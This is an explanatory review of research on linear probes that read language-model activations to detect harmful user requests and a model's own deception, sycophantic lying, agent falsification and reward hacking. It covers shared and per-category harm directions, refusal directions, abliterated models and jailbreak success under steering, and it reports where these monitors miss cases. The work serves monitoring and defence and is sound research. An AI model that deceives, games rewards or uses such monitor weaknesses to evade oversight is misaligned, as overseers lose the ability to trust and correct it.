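# Probing model internals to detect several kinds of harmful intent with shared representations

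## What is a harm probe, and what can several probes share?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one piece at a time. Companies run such models as chatbots, coding tools and agents, and they want to know when a user is trying to build a weapon or defraud somebody, or when the model itself is deceiving the person it works for. The usual safeguard is a guard model, a second language model that reads the conversation and classifies it. A probe is a small classifier that instead reads the numbers the first model computes while processing the text. It needs less computation than a guard model and doesn't change the first model's weights. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) traces linear probes back to Alain and Bengio, who used them to identify image categories from the internal computations of vision networks.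 Later researchers applied them to language models, at first to predict whether a statement was true.

An operator has to watch for several kinds of harm, such as weapons, fraud and hate speech, and so wants a probe for each. These probes could be entirely separate or share some parts.

### From text to a score

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers). The vectors pass through a stack of layers. At each layer the model adds two things to a token's vector: the output of an attention step, which brings in information from that token and the ones before it, and the output of a small feed-forward network. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, write the update for token t at layer l as

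h(t, l) = h(t, l−1) + Attn + MLP.

The vector h(t, l) is the token's activation at that layer, also called its hidden state. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers, and each token's activation at each layer is a vector of 8,192 numbers.

The first step in building a linear probe is choosing a layer. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) used cross-validation to compare the layers of Llama-3.3-70B and chose layer 31. Accuracy rose until about layer 30 and then fell slowly.

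A prompt of 200 tokens yields 200 vectors at that layer, and pooling reduces them to the single vector x that the classifier needs. Last-token pooling keeps only the final vector, on the assumption that attention has already carried the earlier context into it. Mean pooling takes the average. Attention pooling learns which tokens matter by training a query vector q, which gives token t the weight exp(q·x_t) / Σ exp(q·x_j), and x is the weighted average. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, a 2026 paper on probing forecasts, points out that the context carried forward to later tokens is compressed and filtered, so pooling over the sequence recovers signal that no single position keeps. This fits the results of McKenzie and colleagues, in which attention, mean and a related softmax pooling did best and last-token pooling was consistently poor.

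The probe then computes

p = sigmoid(w·x + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The weight vector w has one entry for each number in x, and b is an offset. The dot product w·x measures how far x lies along the direction w, and the sigmoid converts w·x + b to a value p between 0 and 1. Logistic regression finds w and b by minimising prediction error on labelled examples. A cruder method, which often does nearly as well, sets w to the mean activation of the harmful examples minus the mean of the harmless ones. The operator then picks a threshold τ and acts on any input with p above it. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes this sequence, and its findings informed probes that Google now runs on its Gemini models.

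A probe's direction w is one of several that can separate harmful from harmless prompts, so it isn't "the harm direction" of the model. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, fitted directions to the same activations at the same layer under two pooling rules, one taking the maximum over the content tokens and the other using the last token. The two directions were about 73° apart, yet each still separated harmful from harmless prompts well under the other's pooling rule. Any test of whether two harms "share a direction" therefore has to use the same layer and pooling rule for both.

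### Measuring a probe

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful examples that a detector flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless ones it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. AUROC summarizes this trade-off across all thresholds as the probability that the detector scores a random harmful example higher than a random harmless one. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

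AUROC needs no threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing probes, but it can hide how a probe performs at the low FPR it would need in deployment. Suppose one request in a thousand is harmful. At an FPR of 1% and a TPR of 80%, a million requests produce 800 correct flags and 9,990 false ones. An operator who can't accept that ratio has to lower the FPR further, where detectors with nearly equal AUROC can differ in how many harmful requests they catch. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by tool-using agents, reports a falsification probe with a nearly perfect AUROC that misses four out of five cases at an FPR of 1%.

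| Probe | Target | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llorente-Saguer | harmful requests, average over 12 small models | 0.982 | 79.7% |
| McKenzie and colleagues | high-stakes conversations, average over six datasets | above 0.91 | 43% |
| *AgentDecept* | falsification by an agent | 0.979 | 18.9% |

The rows come from different data and aren't a ranking of methods. For *AgentDecept*, raising the permitted FPR from 1% to 2% increases the TPR from 18.9% to 56.8%, so small changes in the threshold greatly affect the TPR in this range.

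### Whose intent?

"Harmful intent" covers two things in this literature. One is the intent of a user who asks for help with something harmful, such as the cyber-attack requests that Kramár and colleagues try to catch. The other is the model's own misconduct, when it lies, hides what it did, or games the measure it was supposed to satisfy, as in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026). Either can occur without the other. A model can deceive a user who asks an ordinary question, and it can respond honestly to a user who wants to poison someone.

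The difference affects which tokens a probe should read. For deception, Bajwa and Poesio present the same factual sentence as the model's response under two system prompts, one describing an honest assistant and the other a deceptive one. Their probe reads only that sentence, because if it also read the system prompt, it could just detect the word "deceptive". For high-stakes conversations, they let the probe read all the content words, since the stakes depend on the situation and any speaker can raise them.

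High stakes is a third target for probes. McKenzie and colleagues define a high-stakes context as one in which the model's outputs could have substantial real-world consequences. Somebody asking for urgent help with a failing dam fits this definition without intending any harm. Their results are therefore only indirect evidence about detecting intent, though they are good evidence about how probes work and how much compute they use.

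Even for user requests, hardly any datasets record what the user wanted. Annotators judge whether the text is harmful and infer the intent from that. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) sorts prompts into benign, dual-use and malicious using the prompt alone, and its classifier tends to label dual-use prompts malicious. People also find intent hard to infer. For *Paved with True Intents* (2026), Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues had annotators write down the intent behind 1,275 difficult prompts and label each as safe or harmful. Agreement between annotators was a Cohen's kappa of 0.55 (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), and the new labels matched the original dataset's for only 72% of the prompts. The prompts were chosen for being borderline, so both figures would presumably be higher on ordinary traffic.

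A probe trained on such labels may learn phrasing rather than intent. Wang and colleagues trained probes to tell malicious prompts from benign ones, then rewrote the malicious prompts to be harmless while keeping their form, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63–92% of the rewritten prompts. When the researchers rephrased the same harmless content in a different style, accuracy returned to 83–100%, so the probes had learned how harmful prompts in those datasets tend to be phrased.

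I don't think this is a reason to reject probes in general, because much of the fault lies in the training data. Llorente-Saguer noticed that every prompt in one popular harmful dataset ends in a full stop, while most in its usual benign counterpart don't. Punctuation alone can therefore separate the two almost perfectly, so Llorente-Saguer stripped it before training. McKenzie and colleagues removed training examples that a simple word-counting classifier could recognise. Their probe then far outperformed word statistics on new datasets, although it still rated a story about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit as high-stakes. A more direct remedy is to vary only the intent, as *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) does with benign, dual-use and malicious versions of the same task, matched in specificity and complexity.

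### Three degrees of sharing

In the loosest arrangement, separate probes read the same fixed activations. Each harm k has its own w_k and b_k, and training one probe does not affect the others. *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (2026) computes a risk score for each harm category from one hidden state in this way, and uses the scores to decide how to steer the model. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026), which covers images as well as text, likewise attaches several heads to one frozen representation. One head sorts inputs into 16 categories, and three others predict how existing guard models would classify them.

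A closer arrangement puts a trained shared layer between the activations and the heads:

z = f(Ux + c), p_k = sigmoid(w_k·z + b_k).

Examples of every harm now shape U and c, so fraud labels can change the input to the weapons head. In multi-task learning, which trains related tasks together, this is called hard parameter sharing. Soft parameter sharing gives each task its own parameters and ties them together. If f is the identity and z is as wide as x, then w_k·(Ux) equals (Uᵀw_k)·x, which is another linear probe on the original activations. The shared layer can help only if it constrains the heads (for instance, a narrow z makes them all use a few common directions), adds a nonlinearity, or changes the solution training reaches when data are scarce.

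The most complete form of sharing is a single detector for every kind of harm. Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Interface*, trained one harmful-or-not classifier per dataset on the final-layer activations of Llama-3.1-8B. On two datasets, which span 14 and 12 categories of harm, the classifiers reached F1 scores (a balance of precision and the share of harms caught) of 83% and 84%. These scores are competitive with guard models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, but the output doesn't distinguish a threat of violence from a privacy breach. A more general probe may also be less accurate. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, studied only deception and found that a universal probe improved AUROC by 0.032, while picking the best probe for each type of deception improved it by 0.108. The larger gain is an upper limit because the probes were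 chosen with the correct answers already known, though their synthetic tests suggest that a developer who knows the type of deception in advance could reach it.

### A simple picture of shared and separate parts

Whether sharing should work depends on how the harms sit relative to one another in activation space. A simple model of this is

average activation for harm k = μ₀ + g + s_k,

where μ₀ is the average activation for benign text, g is the common component (the part of the shift away from benign text that all harms have in common) and s_k is the category component, the part peculiar to harm k. Individual prompts scatter around these averages because they differ in topic, length and style.

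Substituting this into the linear probe gives an average score for harm k, before the sigmoid, of w·μ₀ + w·g + w·s_k + b. For another harm j, only the w·s_k term changes, becoming w·s_j. A probe responds to every kind of harm if w points along g. If w is instead perpendicular to g and lies along s_k, the probe responds to harm k, and to other harms only to the extent that their category components overlap with s_k.

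The split isn't unique, since adding any vector to g and subtracting it from every s_k leaves the sums unchanged. A natural convention takes g as the mean of all the shifts. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) use a slightly different one in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*. For each of 11 categories, they wrote 100 pairs of prompts matched in topic and form, such as a plan for a hidden indoor cannabis farm and the same plan for heirloom tomatoes. They took the difference in mean activation as that category's harm vector. They computed a general harm vector from a further set of pairs pooled across categories, then subtracted from each category vector its projection onto the general one, leaving a category residual orthogonal to it. In their version, categories can differ in how much of the general direction they contain, while the simple picture gives every harm the same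 g. Real categories do seem to need some kind of s_k, since *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) found that harm directions differ between categories in every model it examined, and differ more in the newer ones.

### Why share at all?

One reason to use a probe is that it needs little extra compute. The model has already computed its activations to answer the user, so the probe adds only its own arithmetic. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that their attention probe on Llama-3.3-70B needs about 2 × 8,192 = 16,384 operations per token, while a guard model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion, roughly a million times more. The probe's average AUROC was comparable to that of monitors with 8 to 12 billion parameters. The compute estimate leaves out training and assumes that the operator can access the activations, which someone using a model through a company's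 interface usually can't.

In a summary of the work, McKenzie and colleagues raise the possibility of running more than fifty concept probes on every interaction. By the same arithmetic, fifty attention probes would take about 820,000 operations per token, some 20,000 times fewer than the single guard model. Separate probes already save this computation by reusing the model's activations. Merging them behind a trained shared layer would save very little more, so saving computation is little reason to train them jointly.

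The case for joint learning rests on the other motive, scarce labels. Some harms are rare, or too dangerous to write thousands of examples about, and a detector for them might benefit from also training on harms with plenty of data. The high-stakes experiments are somewhat encouraging. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on about 8,000 synthetic examples from OpenAI's GPT-4o and tested them on quite different material, including medical notes and records of tool use. Adding 32 labelled examples from the target dataset raised average AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, and adding 256 raised it above 0.97. Even with 256 target examples, probes also trained on the synthetic data beat probes trained on the target examples alone.

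So a large general dataset can make a handful of specific examples more useful. But all of those datasets were labeled for the same concept, whereas fraud and weapons are different concepts. In the simple picture, labels for one can help detect the other through g or through any overlap between their category components.

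## Do different kinds of harm occupy the same directions inside a model?

Labels for one harm can help a detector for another, but how much they help depends largely on the size of the common component g relative to the category components s_k. Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, tried to measure the overlap by training a separate probe for each of 55 kinds of harm and comparing the weight vectors. Nearly all of the vectors pointed the same way. However, their measure gives the same result when every harm also has a direction of its own, so this is not strong evidence for a single harm direction.

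### Fifty-five probes

Shah and colleagues took 10 harmful prompts from each subcategory of CategoricalHarmfulQA, a dataset of harmful questions whose subcategories include racial hate, employment scams and weapons. For safe examples, they used 10 prompts from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. They applied probes to the attention output at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, before the model adds that output to the token's vector.

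These probes reached a mean test accuracy of 0.90 and a mean AUROC of 0.97. Probes on the full hidden state had nearly the same accuracy (0.89) but a lower AUROC (0.88). Both sets of figures need some caution because the researchers' 80-10-10 split of twenty prompts leaves only two for testing. The scores must therefore be based mainly on individual tokens, and tokens from the same prompt resemble one another.

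To compare the 55 directions, the researchers stacked the weight vectors into a matrix and computed its singular value decomposition. This finds a set of orthogonal directions and orders them by how much of the vectors' total squared length, or energy, lies along each. If σ_i is the i-th singular value, direction i holds energy σ_i². The effective rank is the smallest number of directions that together hold a chosen share τ of the total:

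K(τ) = min { m : (σ₁² + … + σ_m²) / (σ₁² + … + σ₅₅²) ≥ τ }.

At τ = 0.95, K was 1 in every layer except the second-to-last, so a single direction held at least 95% of the energy in almost every layer. Alibaba's Qwen2-7B-Instruct showed the same pattern, though K fell to 1 only at lower values of τ.

The words that set off the probes are consistent with this result. Shah and colleagues scored the words in 300 prompts from a toxicity dataset and listed the top ten for several probes. The weapons probe at layer 16 and the data-theft probe at layer 19 share nine of their ten words, including "the", "spokesman" and "Fairfield". Grouping the weight vectors by similarity also did not recover the dataset's broader harm categories. The adjusted Rand index, which is 0 for a chance match and 1 for a perfect one, did not exceed 0.072 at any layer.

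Two further tests complicate the idea of a single direction. In one, the researchers removed each probe's direction from the activations,

x′ = x − (x·w_k / w_k·w_k) w_k,

and trained a new probe on what remained. Mean accuracy fell only from 0.90 to about 0.87. Each subcategory therefore has at least one more direction that a probe can use. Shah and colleagues suggest that this may point to a nonlinear representation, but the new probes were linear too, so what they found is more linear structure. The 55 new weight vectors were again nearly parallel to one another, with one direction holding at least 84% of their energy in every layer.

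The other test used unfamiliar data, with 100 harmful prompts from the benchmark HarmBench and 100 school maths problems. The researchers combined the 55 probes by taking the highest score, which adds little when the probes are nearly parallel. Averaged over layers, accuracy was 0.65 for attention outputs and 0.60 for hidden states, compared with 0.50 for guessing. Probes on the middle layers did much better than those on the early and late layers, which tended to classify harmful prompts as safe.

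Some causal evidence suggests that the dominant direction affects a model's behaviour. Subtracting it from Llama's activations during generation cut the success rate of AutoDAN, an automated method for finding prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, from 94% to 50%. In Qwen2 the rate stayed at 100%. It isn't clear why subtraction would make Llama safer, since pushing activations *towards* harm makes a model refuse in the other steering experiments described below. The guard model that classified the responses would count any harmless text as safe, so the intervention may have changed what Llama wrote without changing how it assessed the request.

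### What a rank of one leaves open

An example shows how much category structure can remain when the effective rank is 1. Suppose each weight vector is w_k = g + s_k, where the 55 category components s_k are orthogonal to one another and to g. Each s_k has squared length 1, and g has squared length 20.

Each w_k then has squared length 21, and the total energy is 55 × 21 = 1155. The first singular direction captures the common component of all 55 vectors, so σ₁² = 1 + 55 × 20 = 1101. The other 54 directions have energy 1 each. The first direction therefore has 1101/1155 of the energy, or about 95.3%, so K(0.95) = 1. Any two of the vectors have a cosine of 20/21, an angle of about 18°, even though each harm has its own direction s_k.

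The calculation gives this answer because it doesn't subtract the average weight vector. Subtracting it would remove g and leave 54 equally strong directions, so K(0.95) would be 52. The effective rank that Shah and colleagues report therefore measures how much the probes have in common and gives little information about how many ways they differ.

Small category components can still be useful for detection. Suppose the activations for harm k average μ₀ + g + s_k, and individual prompts scatter around that average with a standard deviation of 0.5 in every direction. The AUROCs of three possible probes are then:

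| Probe direction | Harm k against benign text | Harm k against another harm |
|---|---|---|
| g | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| g + s_k | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| s_k | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Training a probe to separate harm k from benign text produces the probe in the middle row, because g + s_k is the direction that best separates those two groups. This probe separates them almost perfectly but is poor at telling harm k from other harms. The information needed to tell them apart is still present, since a probe along s_k reaches 0.92. The near-parallel probes in the 55-category experiment may therefore reflect the training task, and including other harms in the negative set would favor different directions.

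The s_k probe gets worse as scatter increases. At a standard deviation of 2, its AUROC would be 0.64, while g + s_k would still separate harmful from benign text with an AUROC of about 0.95. Whether real categories are separable depends on the ratio of component size to scatter, which the effective rank of the weight vectors does not measure.

### How the safe set can create a common component

A large g can come from something other than harm. The mean-difference direction for harm k is m_k − m_safe, where m is a group's average activation. When every category uses the same safe prompts, all the directions contain the same term, −m_safe. If differences in topic, length or style separate the activations of Alpaca prompts from those of the harmful prompts, that displacement appears in every category's direction. A displacement of squared length 20 would reproduce the example above exactly,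 even if the 55 harms had nothing in common.

The effect can be large. If the average activations of three groups of prompts have equal length and point in unrelated (orthogonal) directions, the vectors from one group to the other two still have a cosine of 0.5, purely because they start at the same point. Llorente-Saguer removed an artefact of this kind by stripping the full stops from AdvBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. In the 55-category experiment, quirks of the ten Alpaca prompts could have affected every probe.

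*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026) compared two kinds of prompt that Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT refuses: harmful requests, and questions about the model itself, such as what its system prompt says. Classifiers trained to separate each group from neutral prompts gave two directions with a cosine of 0.252, about 75° apart. Another classifier, trained on the two refused groups without the neutral prompts, told them apart with 100% accuracy in cross-validation, and neutral prompts scored about halfway between them. So the two groups differ in a way that doesn't depend on the neutral set. But there were only ten fitting prompts per group, and the two groups have very little vocabulary in common, so the classifier may have relied on wording or topic.

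The other check is to keep a fitted direction and change the safe text. Llorente-Saguer's study of 12 small models allows this. It covers four model families, each in a base version, an instruction-tuned version and an "abliterated" version, from which other developers had removed the direction that produces refusals. For each model, Llorente-Saguer fitted a direction to 100 AdvBench prompts and 100 Alpaca prompts, then tested it on data that had played no part in the fitting:

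| Harmful prompts | AUROC against Alpaca | AUROC against XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0.992 | 0.998 |
| HarmBench | 0.961 | 0.979 |
| JailbreakBench | 0.962 | 0.975 |

XSTest consists of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to "kill" the lights. The AUROCs in the right-hand column, where XSTest is the safe set, are slightly higher than those with Alpaca. If the direction had only marked text as unlike Alpaca, XSTest prompts would have scored high too, and the AUROCs would have dropped. This is good evidence for a common component that survives a change of safe set. It doesn't prove that the component is intent, because many XSTest prompts are questions while AdvBench consists of direct instructions, and sentence form might still help separate them. The benchmarks also pool their harms, so the average could obscure a kind of harm that has little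 of the common component.

On HarmBench, Shah and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.65, while Llorente-Saguer reports an AUROC of 0.961. These figures conflict less than they seem to, because the methods differed. Shah and colleagues averaged over all layers, and their accuracy depended on the probes' thresholds carrying over to new data. Llorente-Saguer chose the best layer for each model on validation data, used ten times as many harmful prompts per direction, and reported AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. A shared direction may rank prompts well but still need a new threshold for each source of text.

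### Two removal tests that appear to disagree

Llorente-Saguer also removed the fitted direction and retrained the probes, but got a very different result from the 55-category study. When the probes took a maximum over all tokens, mean AUROC after removal was 0.598 across the four instruction-tuned models, and it was close to chance in the two Qwen models. When the probes read the last token instead, the mean was 0.780. Llorente-Saguer concludes that the harm signal lies mostly along one direction under each pooling rule.

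Most of the gap between the two studies comes from what each removed. Llorente-Saguer removed the mean-difference direction d. This makes the harmful and harmless averages coincide on the fitting data, so a new linear probe has little left to separate them by. That would happen whether the harms had one direction or fifty-five. Shah and colleagues instead removed the weight vector of a trained logistic probe, which need not be parallel to d. If the two are 45° apart, 71% of the mean difference remains, and a new probe can use it.

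In the example with 55 categories, removing the pooled mean difference would remove the shared component g but leave each category component s_k almost intact. A pooled harm detector would then fail on the remaining activations, while detectors for single categories would still work. A pooled detector's poor score after the removal is therefore not evidence against category components.

### Harmfulness and refusal

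Chat models learn to refuse harmful requests, so a probe that seems to find a shared harm direction might instead be detecting that the model is about to refuse. The two are hard to tell apart on ordinary prompts because models refuse nearly all the harmful ones. To tell them apart, *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* uses harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless ones it refused, such as a question about how to "sever" one's employment with a company.

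The experiments cover Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. A chat model receives the user's instruction followed by a few template tokens that mark the start of its own turn. The researchers read the activations at the last instruction token and the last template token, and checked whether each exceptional prompt was closer to the average refused harmful prompt or the average accepted harmless one. At the last instruction token, the exceptions were mostly closer to the average that matched their harmfulness, while at the last template token they were closer to the one that matched the model's decision. Removing the template tokens also lowered Llama 3's refusal rate on AdvBench from 96% to 58.9%.

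A steering experiment then showed that harmfulness and refusal have separate causal effects. The researchers computed a harmfulness direction at the end of the instruction and a refusal direction at the end of the template. Adding either one to a harmless prompt could make Llama 3 refuse, in 94% and 100% of cases at the best layers. Since refusals alone couldn't distinguish the directions, the researchers appended a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless prompts switched Qwen2's answers towards "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No". In Llama 2, the two directions had an average cosine similarity of about 0.1.

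The abliterated models also support this separation. They had lost the direction that produces refusals, but their detection AUROC was within 0.003 of the instruction-tuned models'. In the four instruction-tuned models, Llorente-Saguer also removed the direction fitted at the last template token, where researchers usually fit the refusal direction. AUROC fell by 0.19 to 0.40 for probes reading that token, but changed by at most 0.02 for probes that pooled over the content tokens.

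The harmfulness signal is useful for a detector because it survives some attacks on refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* fine-tuned models on up to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The models began to accept such requests, but the harmfulness signal at the end of the instruction hardly changed. A detector built from that signal, called Latent Guard, caught 75% of the persuasive rewordings that had fooled Qwen2, while the guard model Llama Guard 3 caught 17.8%. On harmful requests wrapped in jailbreak templates, Latent Guard caught 53.5% and Llama Guard 3 caught 91.4%. Latent Guard also did worse in Llorente-Saguer's comparison, with a true-positive rate of 57.6% at a 1% false-positive rate, against 93.2% for Llama Guard 3.

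Refusal may not be a single direction either. Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that removing one direction from a chat model stops it refusing harmful requests. Khindkar and Povarova cite two later studies: Wollschläger and colleagues found several such directions, and Joad and colleagues extracted one for each of eleven kinds of refusal. Steering along any of the eleven produced refusals about equally well, and the choice of direction mainly affected how the model worded the refusal.

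Khindkar and Povarova tried to split the refusal direction in Gemma-2-9B-IT into parts aligned with harmful requests and parts aligned with questions about the model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a small number of active features chosen from thousands. Switching off the 250 features most associated with harmful requests cut refusals of those requests from 100% to 55% and left refusals of questions about the model at 100%. Switching off the 250 features associated with questions about the model cut refusals of those questions to 35%, while the model still refused 95% of harmful requests.

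They also added the harmful-request direction to questions about the model. Gemma still refused most of them, but the frequency of words such as "dangerous" and "illegal" rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens. Random directions of the same size gave frequencies between 1.13 and 2.16.

Their geometric argument is weaker evidence than these interventions. They describe the usual refusal direction as a mixture of components, partly because its cosine with their harmful-request direction is only 0.68, an angle of about 47°. But both directions were fitted to the same 20 harmful and neutral prompts at the same layer, one as a mean difference and the other as the weight vector of a support vector machine, a linear classifier. With so few examples and thousands of dimensions, much of that angle could come from the fitting.

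### Category directions in the same dataset

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* also examines the dataset that the 55-probe study used, but with mean-difference directions for broader categories. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine of 0.6 with those of the other categories, while the average for the refusal direction was 0.89. The directions for different harms are therefore more similar at the end of the template, where the response is already determined, than at the end of the instruction. Detectors that have to tell harms apart would presumably work better at the earlier position.

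In the 55-category example, an average cosine of 0.6 would put about 61% of the energy in the first direction, far below 95%. The two studies differ in model, token position and fitting method, and any of these could explain the gap. The 55 probes were trained on every token of a prompt, including tokens such as "the" that carry little information about which harm the user intends. This may have inflated the common component.

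The shared safe set also affects the lower figure, a cosine of 0.6. That isn't far above the 0.5 that unrelated groups can have when they share a starting point, so the geometry alone gives little support for either a strong or a weak common component.

Steering gives more direct evidence. The researchers asked Qwen2 whether prompts about hate, harassment and violence could cause harm, and subtracted a harmfulness direction to see whether the answer would change to "No". Subtracting the category's own direction changed the answer for 100% of the prompts, as did subtracting the direction for adult content. The direction for political campaigning changed it for 32%, and the average direction over all categories for 52%.

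The average direction's poor result suggests that category-specific components affect how Qwen2 judges these prompts. If harmfulness were one common component plus noise, the average should have done at least as well as any single category's direction, because averaging keeps the common component and cancels much of the noise. But an average of partly aligned vectors is shorter than the vectors themselves, so a weaker intervention may explain some of the shortfall. The detailed figures also cover only one model and one test category, with the best layer chosen for each direction.

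### Privacy, violence and the effect of vocabulary

Studying a model during training helps show how much of this geometry comes from words alone. *Harmfulness Directions in OLMo*, by Pace, Maruyama and Pacchiardi, follows seven categories of harm through 39 published training checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B. The researchers call the work exploratory, and they posted it on the forum LessWrong without peer review. LessWrong's automated filter rejected an earlier draft, Maruyama and Pace's *harmfulness directions in olmo*, under a rule against text that a language model wrote or edited. The rejection doesn't bear on the measurements, and the researchers have released their code and directions. Still, nobody appears to have checked the results independently, so they deserve less weight than the studies above.

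Maruyama and Pace used 1,000 training prompts per category from BeaverTails, compared with ten in the 55-probe study. They computed mean-difference directions at layer 15, with Alpaca as the safe set. Drugs and weapons, financial crime, non-violent crime and violence formed a fairly tight cluster. Privacy violations were furthest from it, and hate speech and discrimination lay in between. Privacy and hate speech moved closer to the general harm direction during OLMo's instruction tuning, but the seven directions never merged.

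Privacy's separation from the other harms may not mean that the model treats it as a different sort of harm, because much the same arrangement was already visible at step 0. The weights were still random then, so the model could have had no concept of privacy or violence. Activations in an untrained network still depend on the words in the prompt, and prompts about violence and drugs may share more vocabulary with each other than with prompts about somebody's home address. The pairwise similarities changed considerably between step 0 and step 100,000, so training added something, but the early pattern means that the final one can't come entirely from learned meaning.

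Detection scores had the same problem. AUROC was already very high near initialisation for every category. Maruyama and Pace had a language model reword the test prompts to share fewer words with the training set while keeping their meaning. This lowered AUROC at early checkpoints from about 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.8 for some categories. For violence and privacy, AUROC stayed near its maximum even in the untrained model, so some superficial cue must have remained after the rewording.

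The scores made sense only on the matched prompts of Wang and colleagues, where each harmful request has a harmless counterpart with the same structure. On these prompts, the untrained model performed near chance, and AUROC mostly rose with training. When the harmless versions were also rephrased, early scores were high again because the two classes again differed in sentence structure.

Steering separated early directions from late ones more clearly than AUROC did. Directions from the earliest checkpoints tended to produce incoherent text when added to the finished model, and they failed to control refusals even after rescaling. Directions from about step 100,000 onwards changed the refusal rate predictably, which suggests that by then they were picking up something the finished model uses.

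No one has run an equivalent check on the separation of privacy from the other categories. The cosines between categories come from comparing the original prompts with a common safe set from Alpaca, so both vocabulary and the choice of safe set could have affected them. Matched pairs within each category, like those Park and colleagues wrote for their 11 harms, would give a cleaner comparison.

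## Does a probe trained on one kind of harm detect another?

The cosine similarity between two harm directions depends on the safe examples used, the token position and the fitting method. A more direct test is to train a probe on one kind of harm and test it on another. Researchers arrange the results in a transfer matrix, where entry (i, j) is the AUROC of the probe trained on task i and tested on task j. The diagonal entries measure how well each probe does on new examples of its own task.

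A row shows how widely one probe's training carries over, and a column shows which probes detect a given target. The simple model from the earlier sections helps in reading both. Let δ_k = g + s_k be the whole shift from benign text to harm k, and suppose that prompts scatter around their average with standard deviation σ in every direction. On harm j, a probe along δ_i then has

AUROC(i → j) = Φ( |δ_j| cos θ_ij / (σ√2) ),

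where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, |δ_j| is the length of the target's shift and θ_ij is the angle between the two shifts. The length of δ_i drops out, so only the angle and the strength of the target matter.

A high entry can therefore come from a close match or from an easy target. For example, at a cosine of 0.5, another task's probe gets an AUROC of only 0.85 on a target whose own probe gets 0.98, but 0.97 on a target whose own probe gets 0.9999. Comparing each entry with the diagonal entry in its column is fairer than comparing it with 1.

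An entry near 0.5 means that the probe separates harmful from harmless examples of the new task no better than chance. An entry well below 0.5 means that the probe tends to score harmless examples above harmful ones. The direction then carries information about the new task but has the wrong sign, and reversing w turns an AUROC of A into 1 − A. An operator would need labelled examples of the new task to know that the sign was wrong.

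### Five types of truth and two unusual lies

The most thorough of these matrices concerns a model's honesty rather than harmful requests. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) probed Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on five types of true and false statements: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Google's Gemini 3 Pro generated about 1,200 statements for each of the first four types by writing true claims and then negating them in various ways. The 4,000 ethical examples come from an existing dataset of moral judgements.

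Two more datasets contain less common kinds of lie. In the one for sycophantic lying, the researchers asked the model science and maths questions, then asked again with a message in which a supposed expert gave a biography and favoured a particular answer. A response counts as a lie if the model switches from its original answer to the expert's. The honest cases use the same question and biography, but the expert favours the answer the model had already given.

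The other dataset, called expectation-inverted, puts true and false statements after the instruction "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world". A true statement then violates the user's expectations, so the researchers label true statements as lies.

Logistic probes trained on the mean activation of the response at layer 33 all scored above 0.95 on their own datasets. Probes for the five truth types transferred well to one another (0.99 from definitional to empirical, for example), but they scored only about 0.55 on both unusual datasets.

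In the other direction, the probe trained on expectation-inverted lies scored about 0.28 on the truth types, or 0.72 with its sign reversed, probably because it had partly learned literal truth, which carries the opposite label in its training data. But literal truth can't fully explain the results. If the instruction to play a dishonest person had left the model's representation of truth unchanged, the truth probes would have scored near 0 on the inverted data, but they scored 0.55.

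Ying and colleagues also tried to predict the matrix from the probes' weight vectors. The ordinary cosine did this poorly (R² = 0.56), and it was close to zero even for some pairs that transfer almost perfectly. They replaced it with

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / √( w_Aᵀ Σ w_A · w_Bᵀ Σ w_B ),

where Σ is the covariance of the test activations. This gives little weight to directions in which the activations hardly vary, and fewer than 100 of the 8,192 dimensions account for most of the variation. R² rose to 0.98. A low cosine between two trained weight vectors is therefore poor evidence that the probes won't transfer.

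The 0.98 is less surprising than it looks, because the formula is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If the target's own probe is nearly perfect, any probe whose scores correlate strongly with it must also do well. Computing this correlation requires the target's probe, and therefore labels for the target, so it can't predict transfer to a harm that nobody has labelled yet.

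Chat training seems to move sycophantic lying away from other types of falsehood. The researchers trained new probes in base models, which have learned only to continue text, and in the chat models that developers made from them. Probes for the truth types reached 0.74 on sycophancy in the base versions of both Llama-70B and Llama-8B, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. Two Qwen models showed the same decline, but only when the researchers regularised the probes more heavily. A transfer matrix measured on a base model may therefore not describe the chat model made from it.

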